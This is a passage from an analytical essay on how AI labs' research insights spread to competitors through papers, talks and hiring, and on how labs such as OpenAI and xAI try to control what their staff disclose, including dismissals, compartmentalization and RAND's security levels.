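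The field is now closest to the second row. OpenAI withheld most details of o1, for example, but DeepSeek already had a published algorithm. Hints have therefore probably become more valuable since the leading labs became secretive. They could become less valuable if followers also stop publishing. Epoch notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed, although a lab can withhold weights and still publish papers.

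### Informal disclosure compared with publication

Followers still get much more usable knowledge from formal publications, but talks, podcasts and social media can give them newer knowledge from the labs they most want to copy. How the two compare depends on how detailed the content is.

| Level | Formal publication | Informal disclosure | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Usually unnecessary after a release | Matters most before a release | The product itself |
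| Direction | Clearer, but often late or missing | Earlier, but easier to misread | Independent discovery |
| Recipe | Much better | Fragments only | Hiring |
| Fine settings and tacit knowledge | Some settings, little skill | Little, except between specialists in private | Hiring |

A released model is better proof that something is possible than a paper or a podcast. Informal disclosure adds information only when the result is still secret, as with OpenAI's olympiad model, or when the product doesn't show where an improvement came from, as with pretraining in Gemini 3. Both cases are well documented, but no follower has said that such a remark changed its plans.

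Talk competes best with publication in showing followers which direction to take. When a leading lab publishes nothing, its employees' remarks may be the only direct information about its approach. RoseTTAFold shows how far a skilled team can get with such remarks, though experts can also misread them, as Lambert did when he guessed wrong about o1. Judging from only a handful of cases, talk now seems to matter about as much as the leaders' papers for conveying direction, but an official post like OpenAI's on o1 can still make it almost redundant.

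Publication is by far the most important channel for recipes, and this is the best supported of the four judgments. Anyone can check it by comparing the three Chinese reports with the public remarks of OpenAI's staff, which leave out much of what the reports contain. Private conversations might include more, but a recipe is usually too long to pass on that way.

Hiring probably transfers detailed settings and tacit knowledge better than any paper or conversation does. The evidence for this is Collins's study of lasers and data on the productivity of companies that mostly don't build frontier models. No study has followed a researcher from one leading lab to another and measured how many weeks the new employer saved.

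## Whether labs do and can control what their staff say

A lab can decide not to publish a paper, but it can control a talk, a post or a conversation only by restricting the event, punishing the speaker afterwards, or keeping most employees from learning the secret. Most of the public evidence about such efforts concerns OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

### A recording that came out four months late

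Noam Brown gave his lecture on planning in game-playing programs in May 2024, while OpenAI was working on o1. Irpan points out that recordings from the lecture series usually go online within a few days, but Brown's appeared only in September, after the release of o1-preview. Irpan passes on the guess that Brown or OpenAI had asked for an embargo. The university had announced in advance that it wouldn't record the lecture. This fits the guess because it shows that someone had already arranged a restriction, but it doesn't show who asked for it or why.

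If OpenAI did ask, its request was mild. Brown could still speak to a room full of computer scientists, any of whom could repeat what he said. But most potential followers had to wait about four months, and by then OpenAI's official post on o1 had revealed more than the lecture could. A delay like this works well when a lab plans to reveal the direction anyway and only wants to keep its head start until the release.

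Speakers can also withhold information at live events. When taking questions, the o1 team refused to name its failed ideas but did disclose that backtracking had emerged from a simple baseline. Preparing speakers seems to protect the details of a method better than the general direction of the research.

### Staff who lost their jobs

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. On Patel's podcast that June, he said he had written a document the previous year about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need as it approached AGI. He removed a reference to a future computing cluster, then sent the document to three outside researchers for comments. He said such sharing was normal practice at the time. According to Aschenbrenner, when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

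Aschenbrenner thinks a different document mattered more, a memo he had sent to members of OpenAI's board. In it, he warned that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its methods. By his account, OpenAI told him that this memo was the reason he was fired and not just warned. A spokeswoman for OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the documents. As he describes them, a rival could not have learned how to train a model from either one.

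Benjamin De Kraker left xAI in early 2025 over a social media post that ranked AI models by how well they write code. He had put xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below OpenAI's models and marked its position as to be determined. According to Futurism's *Poster's Paradise*, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job, and he resigned. The company objected that he had mentioned a confidential model, but Musk had announced Grok 3 on the same platform more than a month earlier. Windows Central reports that De Kraker told his followers the ranking was only his opinion and that he didn't know how good Grok 3 would be.

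Another xAI engineer, Sulaiman Ghori, described life at the company on the podcast *Relentless* in January 2026 and had left by the following week. IBTimes UK ran the headline *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job*, but xAI didn't comment, and The Information reports only that he left shortly after the episode came out. The timing is suspicious, especially as Ghori had been praising xAI and looking for recruits a few days before. Still, an xAI co-founder left one day after him because of Lyme disease, so the timing alone doesn't show that the podcast led to Ghori's departure.

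Ghori spoke mostly about operations. He said that xAI held the land for its data centres on short-term leases because this was the fastest way to get permits. He also said that one person was rebuilding the company's main software interfaces with about 20 AI agents, and that colleagues had asked him why one of his subordinates, which was an AI, was absent. A competitor might have learned something about managing engineers, but nothing about how to train Grok. The remarks about permits were more awkward for xAI, which already faced complaints that it was running at least 35 gas turbines in Memphis without the necessary permits.

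In the most recent case, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI says they violated its rules for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

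| Person and employer | What the person disclosed | Outcome | Did it include a training method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI (2024) | A planning document, to three outside researchers | Dismissal | Not by his account |
| De Kraker, xAI (2025) | An opinion about an unreleased model | Resignation after an ultimatum | No |
| Ghori, xAI (2026) | Leases, permits and the use of AI agents | Departure for unknown reasons | No |
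| Three safety researchers, OpenAI (2026) | Confidential information, allegedly, to a safety organization | Dismissal | Unclear |

None of these cases clearly involves a method that would have helped a rival. Embarrassment is a plausible motive at xAI, where one engineer ranked the company's product below a competitor's and the other made its building permits sound improvised. It explains the OpenAI cases less well, since OpenAI seems to have cared more about who may give internal documents to outsiders, even those who don't build competing models.

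By contrast, the people who gave away the most useful hints, such as Brown, Alexander Wei and Oriol Vinyals, were usually announcing a success for their employer. There is no sign that OpenAI or Google punished any of them.

Labs may still punish leaks about methods without saying so publicly. A lab that dismisses someone for revealing a technique has good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would confirm that the technique works. De Kraker's case became known because he posted about it, and Ghori's because the podcast was already public. An engineer dismissed for telling a friend too much might also prefer to keep it private. Quiet enforcement could be common, but it can only deter employees who find out about it.

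The law is easier to apply when someone copies files than when someone makes a remark at a party, because copying leaves records that prosecutors can use. In the Google case that Aschenbrenner cites, the indictment describes how the engineer pasted code into Apple's Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to another account. He avoided detection for a while, but prosecutors could later trace the uploads.

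### Keeping secrets from colleagues

Labs can limit what their staff disclose by limiting what they know. While OpenAI was developing o1, only staff cleared for the project could talk about it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which draws on a Financial Times report. OpenAI calls this practice "information tenting". City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that it applies even to senior staff, that teams now develop sensitive projects on isolated, offline systems, and that the restrictions have frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. One person complained to the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing". OpenAI has since refined the system.

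Tenting didn't keep o1 entirely secret, since rumours about Q* and the code name Strawberry got out. But outsiders couldn't work out the method from them, and Rush and Ritter still had four candidates for it after the release. That would make sense if tenting protects a method much better than it hides a project's existence, although ordinary discretion could have had the same result.

OpenAI tightened its controls further in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) describes stricter handling of sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, and reports that the effort sped up after DeepSeek released R1, allegedly trained in part on ChatGPT's outputs. Limiting what employees can discuss does not prevent this kind of copying, known as distillation, and a lab that wants to stop it has to monitor its customers.

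OpenAI also looks for the sources of leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes a tool with access to internal documents and to employees' emails and Slack messages. When a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which finds files or channels containing the same information and lists who could see them. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

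Such a tool is suited to leaks to the press. If an engineer tells a friend at another lab that a training method works, no article appears and the security team has nothing to search for. OpenAI can therefore investigate an embarrassing leak much more easily than one that helps a competitor catch up.

### What stricter control would take

RAND's study sets out five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and is meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. Most of the measures concern computers and buildings, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list many that would change what employees can say and to whom.

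| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that affect talk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover algorithmic insights |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Awareness training, sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, reminders to people who leave |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Code names for restricted areas of research, a separate confidentiality agreement for each area, background checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
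| 4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | Review of media appearances, publications and social media, approval of foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships, soundproof rooms |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No discussion outside secure areas, no remote work, travel bans for some roles, possibly housing on site |

Level 5 is only supposed to offer a plausible defence, because nobody can promise to keep out a major intelligence service.

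The study illustrates the levels with an invented company in which one team has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the savings depend on the mix of training data. With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the head of the training team gives her a summary. At level 3, the two teams work under code names and the company logs the transfer of the summary. At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and a hidden marker in her copy would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the training recipe.

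Dr. Chen gets a summary at every level from 2 up because she can't do her job without it. But a summary is easy to repeat in conversation. If she learns that the method depends on having a lot of worked mathematics in the data, she can point someone in a useful direction without having seen the recipe. Compartmentalization greatly reduces the damage she can do, but a determined elicitor could still learn something useful from her.

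The canary trap, another level 4 measure, has a similar limitation. A lab gives each group a slightly different version of a document, such as a training recipe with one altered setting. If a version turns up outside, the lab knows which group leaked it. This works for details, but a lab can't put an identifying marker in a general claim, such as that reinforcement learning works on proofs, because everyone would phrase it in much the same way.

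Review of media appearances and social media first appears at level 4, alongside soundproof rooms. This seems odd because level 4 is designed to resist state agencies, while anyone can listen to a podcast. A lab worried about staff revealing hints in public would want reviewers long before it shielded its meeting rooms against radio signals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for introducing review earlier, since they present the levels as rough benchmarks, not a checklist. Reviewers would still catch more in a blog post than in a live interview.

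It is hard to tell how close the labs are to any of these levels. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on protecting AI from the most capable states, informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs were at the end of level 2 or the beginning of level 3 (Thiergart 2025, in *Security*). She thought a few were working on parts of level 4 and others were well behind. She used RAND's older scale, which covers model weights. Weights are easier to secure than ideas, so labs may be further behind in protecting insights.

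### The dispute over cost

The experts in RAND's study largely agreed about security levels 1 and 2, which are mostly good practice and cost little. They also agreed that compartmentalization is essential, but disagreed about the expensive measures. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing, was worth the money, while most from intelligence considered it essential against hostile states.

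Measures that would slow research or change a company's culture were even more controversial. Supporters of strong security admitted that it would be very expensive, and sceptics admitted that weaker measures wouldn't stop a capable state. They disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

Thiergart wants labs to be able to reach the highest security level for model weights, but thinks the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programmes would reduce their productivity far too much. She also considers American security clearances too slow for the industry and notes that many of its technical staff aren't US citizens. This is a serious obstacle to level 5, at which RAND would limit some insights to people cleared by a single country. Also, few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

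Aschenbrenner argues that America is better off moving at 90 percent of its current speed and keeping its secrets than moving at full speed and losing them. He concedes that the tradeoff is different for a single lab, since slowing down by 10 percent could put it behind other American labs that don't take the same precautions.

A small calculation shows when he is right. Suppose the leading lab makes one unit of progress a month. A follower makes 0.6 units on its own and gains 0.3 from leaks of every kind, so the lead grows by 0.1 a month. Suppose the leader then adopts measures that slow its own progress to 0.9 units.

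- If leaks fall from 0.3 to 0.1, the follower makes 0.7 units a month and the lead grows by 0.2, twice as fast as before.
- If leaks fall only to 0.25, the follower makes 0.85 units and the lead grows by 0.05, half as fast as before.

The measures are worthwhile only if they slow the follower more than they slow the leader. That is hard for rules about talk to achieve, because they don't affect distillation, published papers or independent discovery. Awareness training and a quick check of slides could easily meet the condition because they hardly slow the lab's own work. Banning researchers from conferences might not, particularly since they also go there to learn. The steel engineers in von Hippel's study got help from rivals because they gave it, and if a lab silences its staff, others may stop telling them things.

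### Can a lab keep secrets like a trading firm?

Aschenbrenner believes that labs could protect their secrets much better without extreme measures. He gives the example of quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street, which use mathematics and software to find profitable trades. These firms have kept their edge, even though several people told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour.

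The comparison is encouraging but selective, because a trading firm that lost its secrets would probably shrink and not be held up as a model. Even Jane Street sued the investment firm Millennium and two former traders in 2024, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy. The suit was meant to protect the strategy's details, but a lawyer let slip in court that it involved options in India.

Trading firms can also make employees wait months before joining a competitor, which gives short-lived secrets time to lose their value. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements of this kind. Departing researchers must still keep trade secrets confidential, but they can start work at a rival the next day, and they remember which experiments failed.

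A trading firm can also make money from a strategy without showing it to anyone, whereas an AI lab has to sell its product, and a released model shows everyone who tries it what is possible. A lab can therefore protect its lead by keeping quiet about a model's visible features only until the release, though staff may have the model for weeks before then, as they did with Mythos Preview.

Labs also rely on hints to attract investors and recruits well before a release. An applicant who turns down the job takes those hints elsewhere. Competitors also recruit aggressively. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper, offering them a senior position.

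His strongest point is that a lab could closely vet and monitor the few dozen people who need to know how to implement a breakthrough. But more people have to know the basic idea, because engineers have to adapt the software to it, managers have to give it compute, and safety staff have to test the result.

The size of the group makes a big difference. Suppose that each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of telling someone at a rival lab, independently of the others. If 40 people know how to implement a method, the chance of at least one leak within six months is

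1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 21 percent

If 400 people know the basic direction, it is

1 − 0.999²⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 91 percent

To reduce the larger group's risk to 21 percent, each member would have to be one-tenth as likely to leak. They may instead be more likely to leak than members of the smaller group, because a research direction takes only a sentence to explain and sounds harmless. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Aschenbrenner could be right that a lab can protect its recipes, yet too optimistic about whether it can protect its ideas.

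### When physicists stopped publishing

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret in case Germany used them to build a bomb. Most opposed this, and Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its evidence that fission releases extra neutrons anyway, and physicists everywhere could conclude from it that a chain reaction might be possible.

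Szilard did better with a narrower request. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it could be used in a reactor to slow them down. Szilard asked him not to publish the result. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd and lost his temper, but eventually agreed. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong and ruled graphite out. With no American result to check against, the German project relied on heavy water, which was very scarce.

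Aschenbrenner, who takes the story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks this mistake doomed the German project. That may be too strong, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected impurities had spoiled the measurement and told the army, and the project had many other problems. But Fermi's silence at least removed an easy way to correct the error.

This example is close to the case of a follower choosing between two directions. The secret was a single measurement, few people knew it, and a rival had just reached the wrong answer. Fermi could also see why secrecy mattered, because he had fled fascist Italy and Germany was already at war with Britain. But an AI researcher at a party may be talking to a former classmate who works for another American company, and may not consider that company dangerous.

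Silence can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that both countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. If researchers at a leading lab suddenly refused to discuss a technique they used to talk about freely, competitors could draw a similar conclusion. A lab that is equally reserved about all its work reveals less, but it has to withhold a lot of harmless information.

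### What secrecy costs

Four of the six people in the table of enforcement cases worked on safety. The sample is too small to show that labs target safety staff, who also have more contact with outside organizations than most engineers and more reason to share what worries them. But the dismissals could easily discourage others from asking outsiders for advice, even on documents that contain nothing a competitor could use.

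Strict compartments would make safety research harder inside a lab as well. To predict whether a model will learn to cheat, a researcher may need to know exactly what the developers rewarded. Under RAND's scheme, the team that owns the method would write the summary and choose what to leave out. That is fine for Dr. Chen, who only wants to choose better data, but it works poorly for a reader who is supposed to find the team's mistakes.

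Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because of concerns about trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since an evaluator with deep access to a model could reveal how it works. But a lab that can remove training details may also be able to remove unflattering results. A narrower agreement could let the lab delete descriptions of its methods while leaving evaluators free to publish their findings.

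The public also loses information that has no value to competitors. Ghori's remarks about temporary leases would hardly help anyone build a better model, but they could interest people in Memphis, where the data centre's turbines added to air pollution. If he did lose his job because of the podcast, other employees have a reason to avoid such subjects, whether or not xAI intended this.

Some disputes concern internal complaints rather than leaks. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which the engineer Devin Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. He says he had repeatedly complained to his supervisors. A court has yet to rule on his claims. If employees believe that complaining internally is dangerous, those with serious worries have more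 reason to go to a journalist, and the lab then loses control over what else they reveal.

RAND includes whistleblower protection at level 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as a way for staff to report security concerns without fear of reprisal, which is narrower than the name suggests. It would protect someone who reports a colleague for taking documents home, but not necessarily someone who reports that the company is about to release a model too early. At level 4, the lab would also monitor building entries, unusual meetings and the content of messages. This monitoring can identify staff who are talking to a regulator as well as those talking to a competitor.

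American law limits how far employers can restrict what their staff say. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from reporting possible securities violations to it. Labour law lets most employees who aren't managers discuss their pay and working conditions with one another. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to their superiors. Public pressure can limit employers further. In May 2024, after press reports, OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees could lose their shares for criticizing the company. These protections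 mostly cover complaints and reports of wrongdoing, so a lab can still dismiss an engineer for explaining its training methods on a podcast or at a party.
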